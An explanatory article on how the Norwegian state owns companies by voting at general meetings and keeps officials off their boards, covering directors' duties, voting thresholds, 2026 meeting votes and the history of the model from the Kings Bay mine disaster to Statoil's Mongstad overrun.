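# State ownership through the shareholders' meeting instead of board seats

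## What does it mean to own a company through its shareholders' meeting?

A government can own all or part of a company by holding its shares, much as a pension fund or a private investor would. It can then receive dividends and vote at the general meeting, where shareholders make decisions. Some governments also put an official, or someone else who speaks for the minister, on the board of directors.

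The Norwegian state owns large stakes in dozens of companies, including some of the country's biggest, but places no representatives on their boards. Under this general-meeting model of state ownership, the responsible minister acts as owner by voting at the general meeting. Between meetings, the ministry talks to the company but cannot give it orders.

Since mid-2026, people in the United States have publicly discussed a government stake in frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), including a proposed stake in OpenAI. A government that bought a stake would have to decide whether to seek board seats or only vote at the shareholders' meeting, as Norway has long done.

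### How much Norway owns

On 31 March 2026, the Norwegian state had direct stakes in 68 companies, managed by 13 ministries. This is the newest full count, from *Statens eierrapport 2025*, the annual State Ownership Report of the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries. The companies employed more than 333,000 people, and the state's holdings were worth NOK 1,296 billion at the end of 2025. That total is a little rough because it adds the market value of listed companies to the book value of unlisted ones. The ministry's *What the State owns*, a list dated 1 July 2026, has 69 entries because one company split in two in the spring.

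It is a mixed bag. An opera house is in there, as are four regional health authorities, the wine and spirits monopoly and a seed laboratory. The ministry classes 44 of the 68 as companies with a public-policy job to do. Another 20 mainly compete with other businesses, and from these the state wants the highest possible return over time "in a sustainable manner". Most of the money is in this commercial group, and most of that is in a handful of listed companies. Five of the best known are:

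| Company | Business | State's share | Value of the stake, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinor | Oil and gas | 67% | NOK 406 billion |
| DNB | Banking | 34% | NOK 141 billion |
| Kongsberg Gruppen | Defence and maritime technology | 50.004% | NOK 114 billion |
| Telenor | Telecommunications | 53.97% | NOK 108 billion |
| Norsk Hydro | Aluminium | 34.26% | NOK 53 billion |

Four of the five percentages are just above a third, a half or two-thirds, the fractions at which a shareholder in a Norwegian company gains extra power.

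The Norwegian Government describes direct ownership as holding substantial stakes in a small number of companies. This is separate from the Government Pension Fund, the well-known oil fund, which spreads its money widely across many kinds of financial asset. A minister with 67% of Equinor is in a very different position from a fund manager with small holdings in many assets.

### Who decides what

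A limited company is a legal person, separate from its owners. It holds its own property and owes its own debts, and if it goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose only what they put in. But a company cannot read a budget or sign a contract itself, so company law has to settle which people act for it and on which matters. In Norway, a company acts mainly through three organs: the general meeting, the board and the chief executive.

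*How state ownership is exercised*, part of the Norwegian Government's 2022 white paper on ownership, gives the governing rule in company law: "The shareholders exercise supreme authority in the company through the general meeting." Shareholders normally vote in proportion to the shares they hold. They elect directors and set their pay, approve the annual accounts, choose the auditor, and decide on changes to the share capital and to the articles of association, which are the company's constitution. They also vote on the dividend, but in a partly state-owned company they cannot approve more than the board has proposed, even if one owner holds a comfortable majority.

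The word "through" in that sentence matters a good deal. Outside the general meeting, a minister has no authority in the company at all. If the minister telephones the chief executive with a demand, the call has the same legal force as one from a pensioner with ten shares. (The chief executive may of course take it rather more seriously.)

The board manages the company. Directors set plans and budgets as far as the business needs them, monitor its finances and supervise the people who run it. Under the *Norwegian Public Limited Liability Companies Act* (1997), which covers the large listed companies, a board has at least three members and normally appoints the chief executive. The chief executive, called the "general manager" in the statute, runs the business from day to day and must carry out the board's decisions. The chief executive cannot sit on the company's board, unlike in the United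 States, where chief executives usually do.

In Norway, a company with more than 200 employees must in principle also have a corporate assembly, with two-thirds of its members elected by shareholders and the rest by employees. The assembly elects the board, instead of the shareholders' meeting doing so, and makes certain large decisions proposed by the board. A company can agree with its employees to replace the assembly with extra employee seats on the board, and few companies have an assembly today.

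Shareholders choose the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive, but the board does not take orders from the majority owner.

### Whom a director works for

Once the general meeting elects a board member, her first obligation is to the company as a separate legal person, not to the shareholder who proposed her. She has to help manage it in the interests of the company and all of its shareholders. The same applies to board members the state proposed.

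Directors owe their duty to the company, which makes it tolerable to be a minority shareholder. When the state holds 51% of a company, it can outvote the private investors who own the other 49% on every board seat. If directors served whoever had nominated them, those investors would be handing their savings to agents of the state, which might prefer to spend the money on cheap electricity or jobs in a marginal constituency. Few people would buy shares on those terms, or they would pay much less for them.

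Directors are also personally liable in damages, and in some cases under criminal law, for how they carry out this duty. Acting on the ministry's wishes is a weak defence, because the ministry has no authority to direct them outside the general meeting.

Shareholders acting together through the general meeting, the company's supreme authority, may give the board instructions, even on a single case, and in principle the board has to follow them. Directors must not, however, obey an instruction that breaks the law or the articles. Where there are several shareholders, the meeting cannot order the board to act against their collective interests or to treat them unequally. A separate rule forbids resolutions that give some shareholders an unreasonable advantage at the expense of the others or of the company. An instruction within these limits is lawful, but it has to be a formal decision of the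 meeting, not a private request from one owner to one director.

Directors still have reason to care who elected them, despite their legal duty. The Norwegian state assesses every board member every year, including those not up for re-election, and it can vote to replace directors before their terms end. Anyone who wants to stay on the board of a company with a 51% owner will presumably listen to that owner. The duty allows this, but it doesn't allow directors to obey the owner when they think the company will suffer for it.

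The basic division of work between minister and management does not depend on the size of the state's stake. Knudsen and Fagernæs (2017), in *Statsrådens forvaltning av statens eierskap i selskaper som staten eier alene*, a legal memorandum on the minister's role as owner, conclude that the same company-law principles govern this relationship whether the state owns all or part of a company. If there are other shareholders, the minister must also respect the protections they have.

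### One plant, two routes

A state can influence a company it partly owns in two ways, by having someone on the board or by voting at the shareholders' meeting. A hypothetical example shows how differently these work.

Nordvik Metall is a listed company with three smelters. The state owns 51% and private investors own 49%. The smallest smelter has lost money for four years, and the chief executive wants to close it, which would eliminate 400 jobs in a town with few other employers. The minister would much rather it stayed open. Nordvik has no corporate assembly. The general meeting elects six of the nine board members, and the employees elect the other three.

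Under the Act, the corporate assembly decides on a reorganisation that means major changes for the workforce. If a company has no corporate assembly, the board decides. So the closure is the board's decision, and owning 51% of the shares does not move it to the general meeting.

Suppose first that one of the six shareholder-elected directors is a senior official from the ministry. She receives the papers before the board meets, so she sees the loss forecasts and can ask whether anyone has looked for a buyer, or what it would cost to close the plant over three years instead of one. The main attraction of having her on the board is that she can ask while the decision is still open, when a good question might save the plant or at least reduce the harm from closing it.

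She has one of the nine votes, and she must use it for what she honestly believes is best for Nordvik, whatever the minister wants. If she thinks the company should close the smelter, voting to keep it for the minister's sake would breach her duty and expose her to a claim for damages. But if she votes for closure, the minister has to explain to angry smelter workers why the government's own official supported it. She could withdraw from the case, but then the state would have nobody in its seat when it most wanted someone there.

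The official on the board would learn early of a plan to shut a smelter, but she may not be free to tell the minister. Knudsen and Fagernæs stress that the board is responsible for judging what company information to release, and such a plan could well move the share price of a listed company.

If the state has a vote but no official on the board, the ministry may learn of the closure at one of its regular meetings with the company, or only from the public announcement. If it hears in time, it can ask the same questions about buyers and costs. The board will probably answer a 51% owner carefully, but it may still close the plant.

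If the state wants to keep the smelter running, the minister can ask for an extraordinary general meeting and propose an instruction to do so. With 51% of the votes, the state can pass an ordinary resolution alone. But if the aim is to save jobs at the private investors' expense, the resolution conflicts with the rules that protect them, and the directors may be bound to refuse it. The investors' lawyers could also argue that the Act leaves this kind of decision to the board. The minister would have taken over a decision that normally belongs to the directors, would have to answer for it in parliament, and might expose the state to liability beyond its investment. The Norwegian state is wary of such instructions for these reasons, and also because directors may read one as a vote of no confidence and resign.

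Replacing the board is the more conventional option. Electing directors takes only a simple majority, so the state could vote out all six shareholder-elected members and choose new ones. The new directors would owe Nordvik the same duty as the old ones and would face the same four years of losses. They might reach a different view, particularly if the old board had miscalculated, but they could not lawfully take office bound by a promise to the minister. The furnaces might also have been shut down by the time they first met. Writing a protection for the smelter into the articles would take a two-thirds majority, and the state holds only 51%.

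In a limited company that the state owns outright, the cabinet may also review a decision on major workforce changes when important social considerations call for it. According to Knudsen and Fagernæs, no Norwegian government has used this power.

The minister therefore can't order the plant to stay open by either route. An official on the board gives the state early information and a chance to argue, but faces a conflict of loyalties. The shareholder vote gives the state a say over who the directors are, but it tends to come late. A government with an official on the board still votes its shares, so a state that adopts the general-meeting model gives up the board seat and relies on the vote it already had.

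Some decisions must go to the shareholders. In October 2025 the board of Kongsberg Gruppen announced that it wanted to split off the maritime business as a separate listed company. The ministry had already given its preliminary support, but a demerger needs approval from the general meeting, so the minister had a formal say before it could happen. The state voted in favour at an extraordinary meeting on 22 January 2026, and the new company, Kongsberg Maritime, was trading on the Oslo exchange by late April. The hypothetical smelter closure, which would put 400 people out of work, would not need a shareholder vote because it would change neither the shares nor the articles. A board may choose to put a question of major strategic importance to its shareholders even when no vote is required.

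## How does the Norwegian state govern companies without sitting on their boards?

In every parliamentary period since 2002, the Norwegian government has presented a white paper to parliament, the Storting, explaining how it will act as an owner. The latest is the Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *Greener and more active state ownership*, which the cabinet approved on 21 October 2022. It still appears to be in force, since the culture ministry (Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet) cites the second of the state's ten ownership principles as its reason for publishing its votes on *Protokoller*, a web page of meeting minutes updated in July 2026.

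The 2022 paper dropped the previous government's aim of reducing state ownership and promised a more active owner. It left the division of power between minister, board and chief executive unchanged. "Active" means asking more questions, stating expectations more clearly and using the vote, all within the limits of company law.

### Authority only inside the meeting

Section 5-1 of the Limited Liability Companies Act confines a minister's authority over a company to the general meeting, where the minister votes like any other shareholder. The Act for public companies has an equivalent rule. The same limit applies to parliament, the Storting. Under Article 19 of the Constitution, the government manages the state's shares and the Storting may instruct the government on how to do it, but the Storting has no direct relationship with the companies. If it resolves that a company should do something,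 the resolution binds the company only after the general meeting has adopted it, unless the Storting passes a law instead.

Parliament controls the size of the state's stake. A minister needs Parliament's authorisation to buy or sell shares, or to take part in a share issue that changes the state's percentage.

At the shareholders' meeting, the state can vote on the board's proposals, but it can also ask for a board election when no seat is up, propose changes to the articles, or require the board to present its executive pay guidelines again. Boards sometimes bring their own strategy to the owners. Equinor had its energy transition plan on the agenda in 2025, though the minutes of its latest meeting include no similar item (Equinor, 2026). The state's policy is to vote on such matters unless doing so would upset the division of roles between owner and board.

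### What a third, a half and two-thirds of the votes allow

A minister's power at the shareholders' meeting depends on the size of the state's stake. The Norwegian Government lists four thresholds, shown here with some of the state's holdings in 2026. Yara makes fertiliser, and Andøya Space runs a launch site in the far north.

| Share of capital and votes | What the shareholder can do | State holdings |
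|---|---|---|
| More than one-third | Block decisions that need a two-thirds majority (negative control) | DNB 34%, Norsk Hydro 34.26%, Yara 36.21% |
| More than half | Decide ordinary matters, such as the accounts, the auditor, directors' pay and the election of the board or corporate assembly | Kongsberg Gruppen and Kongsberg Maritime 50.004%, Telenor 53.97% |
| Two-thirds or more | Amend the articles, approve mergers and demergers, raise or reduce the share capital, dissolve the company | Equinor 67% |
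| Nine-tenths or more | Force the remaining shareholders to sell | Andøya Space 90% |

A small difference in shareholding can decide whether the state is able to pass an ordinary resolution alone. It can do so at Kongsberg Gruppen, where it owns 50.004%, even if every other share votes against it, but not at Nammo, an ammunition maker, where it owns exactly 50%.

Turnout also matters, because an ordinary resolution needs a majority of the votes cast, not of all shares. Amending the articles takes two-thirds of both the votes cast and the share capital represented at the meeting. According to the minutes of Telenor (2026), shareholders with 85.29% of the voting shares took part in its annual meeting on 19 May. The state's 53.97% therefore made up about 63% of the votes there, close to the two-thirds it would need to amend the articles alone. With 34% of DNB, the state would have a majority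 at any meeting where less than 68% of the shares voted.

The state takes care to keep its percentage stake in a company unchanged. When a company buys back its own shares and cancels them, every shareholder who did not sell owns a larger percentage. The Norwegian state avoids this by agreeing with the company to give up a proportionate number of its shares. In May 2026, Equinor cancelled 54.8 million shares bought in the market and redeemed another 111.3 million from the state for about NOK 28 billion. The state still owned 67% afterwards. A minister can agree to such a programme without going back to parliament because the state's percentage does not change.

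### Why the state rarely gives orders

The state owns 67% of Equinor, so it could pass a lawful instruction to the board at any shareholders' meeting. In practice it is cautious about doing this on individual matters, and the Norwegian Government gives several reasons.

One problem with giving the board orders through the shareholders' meeting is that nobody would know whom to blame. In the English translation of the white paper, responsibilities in such a case "can be pulverized". Section 6-12 of the companies Acts makes the board responsible for managing the company. Suppose the meeting orders the board to buy a competitor and the purchase goes badly. The directors can say they followed orders, and the minister can say the board runs the company.

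The other reasons are the risks that the minister would run in the smelter example. The state could become liable for more than its investment, the minister would have to answer in parliament for a board's decision, and the directors might resign because they think the owner no longer trusts them. Their resignation would leave the company without a board during the dispute that led to the order.

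The state could have kept the activity inside a ministry or an agency, where ministers give orders every day. It chose a company instead to give managers freedom to act, and regular instructions would take that freedom away. When the government wants something that does not follow from its goal as owner, its policy is to use another instrument, such as a law, a tax or a grant.

These arguments are strongest against one-off orders and weaker against a standing rule known in advance. Equinor has had such a rule since 25 May 2001, when its general meeting adopted a Marketing Instruction on the sale of the company's petroleum together with the state's own. The instruction aims to get the highest total value for both and to divide it fairly. In May 2026 the meeting agreed that the ministry may adjust the instruction as markets change, including its principles for pricing and allocation. The proposal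 received 96.8% of the votes cast, and about 84% excluding the state's shares, so most private investors did not see it as a way for the state to benefit at their expense.

The Marketing Instruction shows that the Norwegian state uses the shareholders' meeting to direct a company when the state has a lasting interest to protect. In that case, it acted openly, by a vote, on a subject it could define beforehand.

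### A year as an owner

Most of the state's work as an owner happens between general meetings. Officials in the Ownership Department of the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries do most of this work for the commercial companies, and sector ministries look after most of the other companies. The ministry describes a typical year by quarter.

Every quarter, ministry officials assess how the company is doing and then meet representatives chosen by its board. These meetings are the core of the owner dialogue. The ministry normally asks the chair to attend regularly if the state owns the whole company, and as often as possible if it owns part. The two sides discuss results and prospects, then any pressing issues. Officials can question a target they find too easy, or ask how entering a new country would affect the company's risk. The company must treat their comments as input, not orders. If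 only managers attend, the state expects them to tell the board what was discussed.

Much of the discussion concerns the state's owner expectations, which the white paper groups under 13 headings, from strategy and risk management to climate, tax and human rights. The state broadly expects companies to have clear goals and to measure whether they meet them. It has more specific expectations that executive pay be "competitive, but not market-leading" and that companies set targets for cutting emissions in line with the Paris Agreement. The state also sets a required rate of return for each commercial company, generally for up to five years. Officials compare this rate with what the company has earned for its owners and with the results of similar companies.

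A board may decide how to work with the state's expectations, and may give one little weight if it has good reasons. But the state also uses these expectations to assess the board. A director who ignores them does not break the law by doing so, though they may find it harder to get re-elected.

In the third quarter, officials analyze the company's performance and its work on the expectations more fully. They use this analysis to plan the coming year, choosing the issues where they think the state can contribute most. They may also meet the entire board.

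The fourth quarter is when officials prepare the state's dividend expectations, which the ministry gives to the board before the board makes its proposal. The timing is important, because the general meeting of a partly owned company cannot raise the board's figure. An owner who waits until the meeting to ask for more has waited too long. (In companies that it owns outright, the state can vote itself a larger dividend.)

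The search for new directors runs through the fourth quarter and into the first. It involves describing the skills the board lacks, looking for candidates, interviewing them and checking references. The search builds on the annual board assessment, which covers how the directors work together, what each contributes and whether the board is the right size. In wholly owned companies, officials interview the chief executive and every director the state has elected, and also try to speak to the employees' directors. Relevant expertise is the main criterion for a seat, followed by capacity for the work and diversity.

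The annual general meeting is normally held in the second quarter. The ministry reviews the previous year, decides how to vote on each item, and votes. It may add an explanation of vote, a short statement of its reasons, which it normally asks the company to record in the minutes. It can do this whether it supports or opposes the board, so it can approve a pay report while publicly stating its reservations.

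Since 2022 the state's policy has been to publish its votes unless there is a special reason not to, such as harm to the company. The culture ministry's list includes minutes from Den Nationale Scene, a theatre in Bergen that held its latest annual meeting on 3 June 2026.

Outsiders can see less of the assessments behind the votes. The Auditor General's office audits how ministers manage the state's shares and sent its latest annual report to the Storting on 27 November (Riksrevisjonen, 2025). In an exchange with four ministers, published in Stortinget's *Innst. 114 S* (2025–26), the office accepted that the white paper does not directly require ministries to publish their own view of whether companies meet the expectations. But it pointed out that the white paper also promises clear expectations and openness about how the state acts as owner. This is a fair point, because a citizen can look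 up how the minister voted on a company's accounts but may not be able to find out whether the ministry thinks the company is doing what the state has asked of it.

### How the state voted in May 2026

The state is most likely to disagree openly with a board about executive pay. In listed companies, shareholders have a binding vote on the pay guidelines at least every four years and an advisory vote on the pay report every year. The state's policy is to vote against schemes that conflict with its own guidelines, unless the board has given a good enough reason for the difference. The board must then explain in its next report how it took the vote into account.

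Telenor's shareholders approved the company's pay report in May 2026 with 74.22% of the votes cast. Telenor's published figures do not show how each shareholder voted, but the state must have supported the report, because it owned about 738 million shares and only 301 million votes were cast against. The report passed because of the state's support, since roughly 70% of the votes cast by other shareholders were against it, with only about 128 million in favour.

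Equinor held its meeting a week earlier, and the state again supported the board on pay. The pay report received 90.37% of the votes, but almost half of the other shareholders' votes went against it.

Equinor's shareholders also rejected seven proposals from investors and campaigners, on subjects ranging from the Barents Sea to Ukraine's energy system. The most popular came from the campaign group Follow This and three institutional investors, who wanted a strategy for creating shareholder value if demand for oil and gas declines. It got 4.36% of the total vote and about 21% of the votes cast by shareholders other than the state, so it would have failed even if the state had not voted.

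The state did not oppose the board on any item at either meeting. Two meetings in one month are too few to show how often it does, and the companies may have settled any disagreements with the state beforehand. A ministry that meets a company every quarter has plenty of chances to object before a vote, and a sensible board will change a proposal that its majority owner is going to reject. The voting figures therefore don't show whether the state was content from the start or had already got its way.

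The Telenor result shows that a large state shareholder can protect a board from private investors. People who worry about state ownership usually expect the government to overrule directors while other shareholders try to defend them.

### When a company does badly

The state follows a set order of steps when a company misses its goals over a long period or departs significantly from the state's expectations. Officials from the Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries first discuss with the company what has gone wrong and what could improve it. The company or the ministry may then carry out an analysis. The board and management present a plan, and officials follow its progress at their regular meetings.

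If this does not work, the state can act at the general meeting. It can record its criticism in an explanation of vote. It can also use decisions about capital, for instance by voting against a plan to raise new money. If the state itself provides capital to a company that competes with others, it normally has to do so on terms a private investor would accept, because the European Economic Area agreement, which ties Norway to the EU's single market, restricts state aid.

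The last step is to replace some or all of the directors. Board members normally serve for up to two years, but the state can ask for an extraordinary general meeting and put an early election on the agenda.

There is no timetable for moving from one step to the next. Officials have to judge how much time to give a board, and a ministry that prefers quiet conversation could let a bad situation continue for a long time. A minister also cannot directly replace a chief executive, since the board normally makes that appointment. She has to persuade the directors or elect new ones who may decide on their own to make the change.

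The state's power to replace a board also varies greatly between companies. It has about a third of the votes in DNB, Norsk Hydro and Yara, so it would usually need support from other shareholders. It has a majority in Equinor, its largest company, and Telenor, its biggest telecoms company, but both have kept a corporate assembly, which elects the board in place of the general meeting. The state can therefore vote on those boards only indirectly, through the assembly. In May 2026, Telenor amended its articles to make explicit that the assembly elects the whole board, including the chair and deputy chair.

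### Who can be a director, and who proposes the names

The state influences companies mainly by electing their directors, but civil servants may not serve as directors if they work in a ministry, or another central government body, that regularly handles matters of material importance to the company or its industry. This rule dates from around 1970 and is in the government's personnel handbook. It is meant to avoid conflicts of interest and protect public trust in the administration's decisions. If an energy official sat on an oil company's board and also prepared a ruling on its licence, for example, competitors would probably doubt her impartiality.

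The bar on officials serving as directors applies only to those whose employer deals with the company or its industry. The state's general policy goes further, and it has no representatives on any company board. Anyone the state helps to elect serves as an individual, with the same duty to the company as the other directors.

Ministers and others in the political leadership of a ministry generally cannot keep or accept directorships, paid or unpaid, with exceptions for positions that raise no problem. The Storting has decided that its members should not be elected to offices in companies under its control, unless it is reasonable to assume that they will not stand for parliament again. Politicians and officials who leave government for a job elsewhere may have to observe a quarantine period.

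Ministry employees can help nominate board members by serving on a company's nomination committee. Several partly owned companies have such a committee, which shareholders elect to propose candidates for the board or the corporate assembly. The state normally proposes an employee of the ministry that manages its shares as a member. At Equinor, the general meeting re-elected all four committee members in May 2026 for two years.

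A seat on the nomination committee gives the ministry considerable influence over who joins the board, but none over what the board does afterwards. The official can hear what the committee has learned about the current directors and argue for or against a candidate. She does not attend board meetings or see board papers as a director would. The Norwegian Code of Practice for Corporate Governance, which investor and business organisations maintain, recommends that shareholders choose committee members to look after the common interests of all shareholders, so she is not supposed to act simply as the minister's agent on the committee.

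The Norwegian Government writes that the state has no representatives on boards "or other governing bodies", but elsewhere it gives nomination committees, where the official sits, as an example of a governing body. It presumably reconciles the two by treating the official as a member who serves all shareholders. Other investors may be less sure of that distinction when the official works for the owner of 67% of the shares. Still, the arrangement keeps her out of business decisions, where a conflict between the company's interests and the minister's would do the most damage.

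Not every company has such a committee. Norwegian law requires one only in financial institutions above a certain size. When the state is the sole owner, it nominates and elects all the directors itself, except any that the employees choose. In a partly owned company without a committee, the state agrees on candidates with the other shareholders.

### What the ministry is allowed to know

An owner with no one on the board depends on what the company chooses to tell it. In partly owned companies, the state does not normally get more information than other shareholders, and it cannot demand more. Its officials can ask Telenor's chair anything at a quarterly meeting, but he may have to decline to answer.

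Under company law's principle of equal treatment, the state should not receive information before other shareholders. If a ministry heard about a profit warning a week early, it could sell shares to people who did not know, or use the time to press for a change that suited the government. Private investors would then pay less for shares in partly state-owned companies, and the state, as the largest shareholder, would bear much of the loss.

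Companies that the state owns outright have no other shareholders to protect, so they can give the ministry more information than they publish. The law requires some of them to send the ministry their board minutes.

The rule has exceptions even in a partly owned company, but the board decides when to use them. It may share information with large shareholders if it has reasonable grounds, based on the interests of the company and all its owners. The Norwegian Government gives two examples. A transaction may be possible only if the major owners will vote for it, so the board needs to ask them first. Or the company may be about to do something that will attract a lot of attention, and large owners may need some warning.

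The Kongsberg demerger appears to fit the first example. The Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries gave its preliminary support before the announcement, so it must have known about the plan before the market did. A demerger needs a two-thirds majority, and the state held just over half of the shares, so it could have blocked the split. There was little point in announcing the plan without knowing the state's position. The other shareholders lost nothing from the state's early knowledge, since every owner received shares in Kongsberg Maritime in proportion to their existing holdings.

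During that period the ministry could not lawfully trade on what it knew. This restriction probably had little practical effect, since a Norwegian minister needs parliament's permission to sell shares.

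## Why did Norway take officials off the boards?

Norwegian ministries used to put their own officials on the boards of state companies. The practice became hard to defend in November 1962, when an explosion killed 21 men in a state-owned coal mine. The top civil servant in the ministry that owned the mine also chaired the company's board. The other parts of the general-meeting model came later, and several also followed expensive mistakes.

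### A coal company run by civil servants

Kings Bay Kull Comp. mined coal at Ny-Ålesund on Svalbard, Arctic islands under Norwegian sovereignty since 1925. *St.prp. nr. 146 (1962–63)* (1963), a proposal to parliament from the industry ministry (Industridepartementet), recounts the company's history. Three private investors founded it in 1916, but it depended on state advances and by 1929 owed the state about NOK 6 million. In 1931 a government commission recommended that the owners hand over their shares for nothing and that a board of ministry officials run the company. The state received all the shares in late 1933, with three trade ministry officials as the registered shareholders.

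The state deliberately put officials on the Kings Bay board because the company had no private investors left to protect, its mine stood idle throughout the 1930s, and a few civil servants could look after it cheaply.

The state started mining again in 1945 because Norway was desperately short of coal and the state wanted to keep a Norwegian settlement in the area. Explosions killed 15 men in 1948, nine in January 1952 and 19 in March 1953. Before the 1953 accident, the board had already proposed stopping production that autumn. The ministry thought it too early to wind the company up, and the mine stayed open for repairs and exploration while the government considered its future. A parliamentary committee insisted that full mining should resume only if the workers' lives and health were reasonably safe. Production resumed, and the mine exploded again on the evening of 5 November 1962.

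### Who sat on the board

The chair was Karl Skjerdal, who held the industry ministry's highest civil service post, *departementsråd*. The commission of inquiry, Granskningskommisjonen (1963), listed him as chair among the people it called in for questioning. The ministry's table of past boards also lists Ludvig Larssen, a mining engineer, and Odd Berg, a consul from Tromsø. The miners' union was represented on the board from 1948 to 1958 but had no seat when the mine exploded.

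Skjerdal's ministry held all the shares, so it elected the board he chaired. He also had authority over the man who inspected the mine. According to Kommunal- og arbeidsdepartementet's *Om eksplosjonsulykken på Svalbard (Ny Ålesund) 5. november 1962* (1963), the labour ministry's report on the disaster, the inspector had two jobs. As safety inspector he answered to the labour inspectorate, which came under the labour ministry. He was also *bergmester*, the official in charge of mining claims, and in that job he answered to Skjerdal at the industry ministry.

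Nobody proved that this arrangement had caused any deaths. The commission strongly criticised the board, the managers, the labour inspectorate and the inspector, but the cause of the explosion was still unknown when parliament debated the case in August 1963. An opposition member suggested that the inspector might have wanted a post on the mainland, and therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with Skjerdal. The prime minister called this a gross insinuation. The suggestion may well have been unfair to the inspector, but the government could not easily refute it, because the chain of command gave him a motive whether or not he acted on it.

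### The government falls

The industry minister, Kjell Holler, resigned in June 1963, saying that somebody else should handle the rest of the case. The opposition was not satisfied and moved a vote of no confidence in the whole government. Labour held 74 of the 150 seats, and the four parties behind the motion also held 74, according to the Reuters report *Govt. in Danger* (Press, 1963). The Socialist People's Party, a left-wing offshoot of Labour, held the other two.

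Prime Minister Einar Gerhardsen defended his ministers on 20 August. His speech contains an early version of the argument that Norwegian ministers still use (Gerhardsen, 1963, in *Hva mer kunne vi gjort?*, "What more could we have done?"). The opposition blamed the government for a shortage of trained staff at the mine. Gerhardsen replied that the board and managers were responsible for hiring, and that a minister cannot and should not take over their work.

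He also listed what the ministers had done. The inspector had reported every year that safety was in order, and had confirmed it when the ministry asked him directly. Officials from the ministry's mining office went to Svalbard each year. Holler himself had been down the mine in July 1962, four months before the explosion, and heard no complaints about safety.

Gerhardsen's list is a reasonable defence of Holler, but it gives little reason to have an official on the board. The ministry's most senior civil servant chaired the board, and the minister still believed that all was well. The seat also weakened Gerhardsen's main argument. A minister can say that an independent board is responsible for staffing, but this is much harder when the chair works in the ministry.

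Gerhardsen reminded parliament that it had known since 1960 that Skjerdal was chair and had not objected on safety grounds. But he accepted that it was a poor arrangement for ministries' top officials to chair or sit on the boards of companies under their own ministry.

The two Socialist People's Party members held the deciding votes. Their leader, Finn Gustavsen, denied exploiting a tragedy. In his speech (*To flertall*, Virksomme ord), he said the case was about breaches of the safety rules and the government's responsibility for failing to act. The motion passed, and the government resigned. Labour had led every government since 1935 and was back in office about a month later.

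Parliament could hold ministers politically responsible without finding that any of them had broken the law. In a note attached to the labour ministry's report, the justice ministry distinguished a minister's constitutional liability, which can lead to impeachment, from political responsibility to parliament (Justisdepartementet 1963). Company law may limit what a minister can order a board to do, but it does not limit what parliament can blame the minister for. Norwegian ministers have since had a strong interest in showing clearly which decisions were theirs.

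### Seven years to a rule

The government had started to act before it fell. On 10 May 1963, over two weeks before the date of the commission of inquiry's report, the industry ministry proposed rules on officials' board service to prevent "unfortunate combinations" of a job in a ministry and a seat on the board of a company under the same ministry. Under them, Skjerdal's position would have been illegal, or at least against the rules.

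On 18 June the Storting unanimously decided not to consider the proposal. The ministry withdrew it in July because it wanted to reconsider the question alongside a planned bill on the legal position of state companies. Gerhardsen told parliament that the next version would be stricter. Meanwhile the ministry replaced the Kings Bay board. The new chair was Finn Midbøe, a judge who had led the first inquiry into the explosion when he was governor of Svalbard. The miners' union also got a seat again.

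The concern about conflicts of interest dates back to Kings Bay. In its 1969–70 session, Parliament restricted civil servants' service on company boards when it dealt with the government's Report No. 9 and the committee's Recommendation No. 91. Today's bar on officials as directors developed from those restrictions.

The law on conflicts of interest changed later. The Public Administration Act barred an official from handling a case if she sat on the board of a company involved in it, but for many years it made an exception for companies that the state or a municipality owned outright. The exception would have covered a company like Kings Bay. In 2009 a parliamentary committee backed a bill to remove most of the exception (Stortinget, *Innstilling fra kommunal- og forvaltningskomiteen om lov om endring i forvaltningsloven*). The change mainly affected municipalities, where politicians and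 officials often sat on company boards. The personnel handbook already kept state officials out of nearly all such posts.

### Statoil and the duty to ask

Once officials were off the boards, ministers needed another way to learn about large decisions before companies made them. This need grew in 1972, when the state founded Statoil, the oil company now called Equinor. *State ownership and innovation in the Norwegian corporate governance debate* (Aanstad and Ørstavik, 2002) reports that state investment in industry grew more than tenfold during the 1970s, and oil was a major reason. The government wanted Statoil to help build a whole Norwegian oil industry. A company with that task could affect jobs, prices and foreign policy, and few politicians were willing to leave it entirely to a board.

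Article 10 of Statoil's original articles of association required the board to submit to the general meeting any matter that raised important political questions or questions of principle, or that could have a large effect on society or the economy. Because the state owned every share, the minister acted as the general meeting. The board also had to submit its plans for the coming year to the minister. Some Norwegian laws still contain a requirement of this kind, known as a submission clause.

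Parliament had a similar rule for ministers. *The State's ownership administration*, the government's account of the system on regjeringen.no, refers to a parliamentary recommendation from 1976–77 on this point. In a company that the state owns outright, the minister needs parliament's consent for decisions that would significantly change the state's commitment or the nature of the business. A very large Statoil project could therefore go from the board to the minister and then to parliament without any official having to attend a board meeting.

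Article 10 gave the minister the early warning that an official on the board would have had. But a minister who has seen a plan and let it go ahead cannot later say that it was a matter for the board alone.

### Mongstad

Statoil's expansion of its oil refinery at Mongstad, north of Bergen, tested the arrangement. In 1987 it became clear that the project would cost roughly NOK 6 billion more than planned, an enormous sum for a Norwegian company at the time. Inge Johansen, the board's chair, and Arve Johnsen, chief executive since the company began, both lost their positions in the crisis of 1987–88.

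Article 10 could not have prevented this on its own. It required the board to tell the minister what Statoil intended to build and what the company thought it would cost, but the board could only pass on the information it had. The minister did not learn from this that the estimate was wrong, and a ministry has few people who can check the budget of a half-built refinery.

An official on the board might have noticed sooner, since directors can ask for figures every month and a minister who sees an annual plan cannot. But Kings Bay is a reason not to assume so, because Skjerdal had full access as chair.

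Unlike in 1963, the government stayed in office after Mongstad, and the people who had run the company left. This is roughly how the model is supposed to work. But the comparison is imperfect because nobody died at Mongstad, and a minister can more easily stay in office after a budget overrun than after a mine explosion.

### Banks, salmon and the stock exchange

By then the state had lost a lot of money elsewhere. Several of its high-technology ventures of the 1970s did badly, and in 1987 it reorganised and partly privatised Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, the arms factory from which Kongsberg Gruppen grew. According to *Historical background*, the government's own account on regjeringen.no, from the post-war years into the 1980s the state often put jobs and regional development ahead of profit, covered heavy losses and put off necessary restructuring. As a result, boards and managers became less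 commercial.

The state then acquired much of the banking system in the crisis of the early 1990s, when losses wiped out the share capital of several banks and it put in new money to keep them running. It later sold most of these holdings but kept a stake in what is now DNB. According to *Norsk eierskap*, an academic study of Norwegian ownership, the state kept a blocking third because members of parliament thought the nationality of large owners mattered. It did not intend to take an active part in running the bank, so a shareholding without a board seat suited its aim well.

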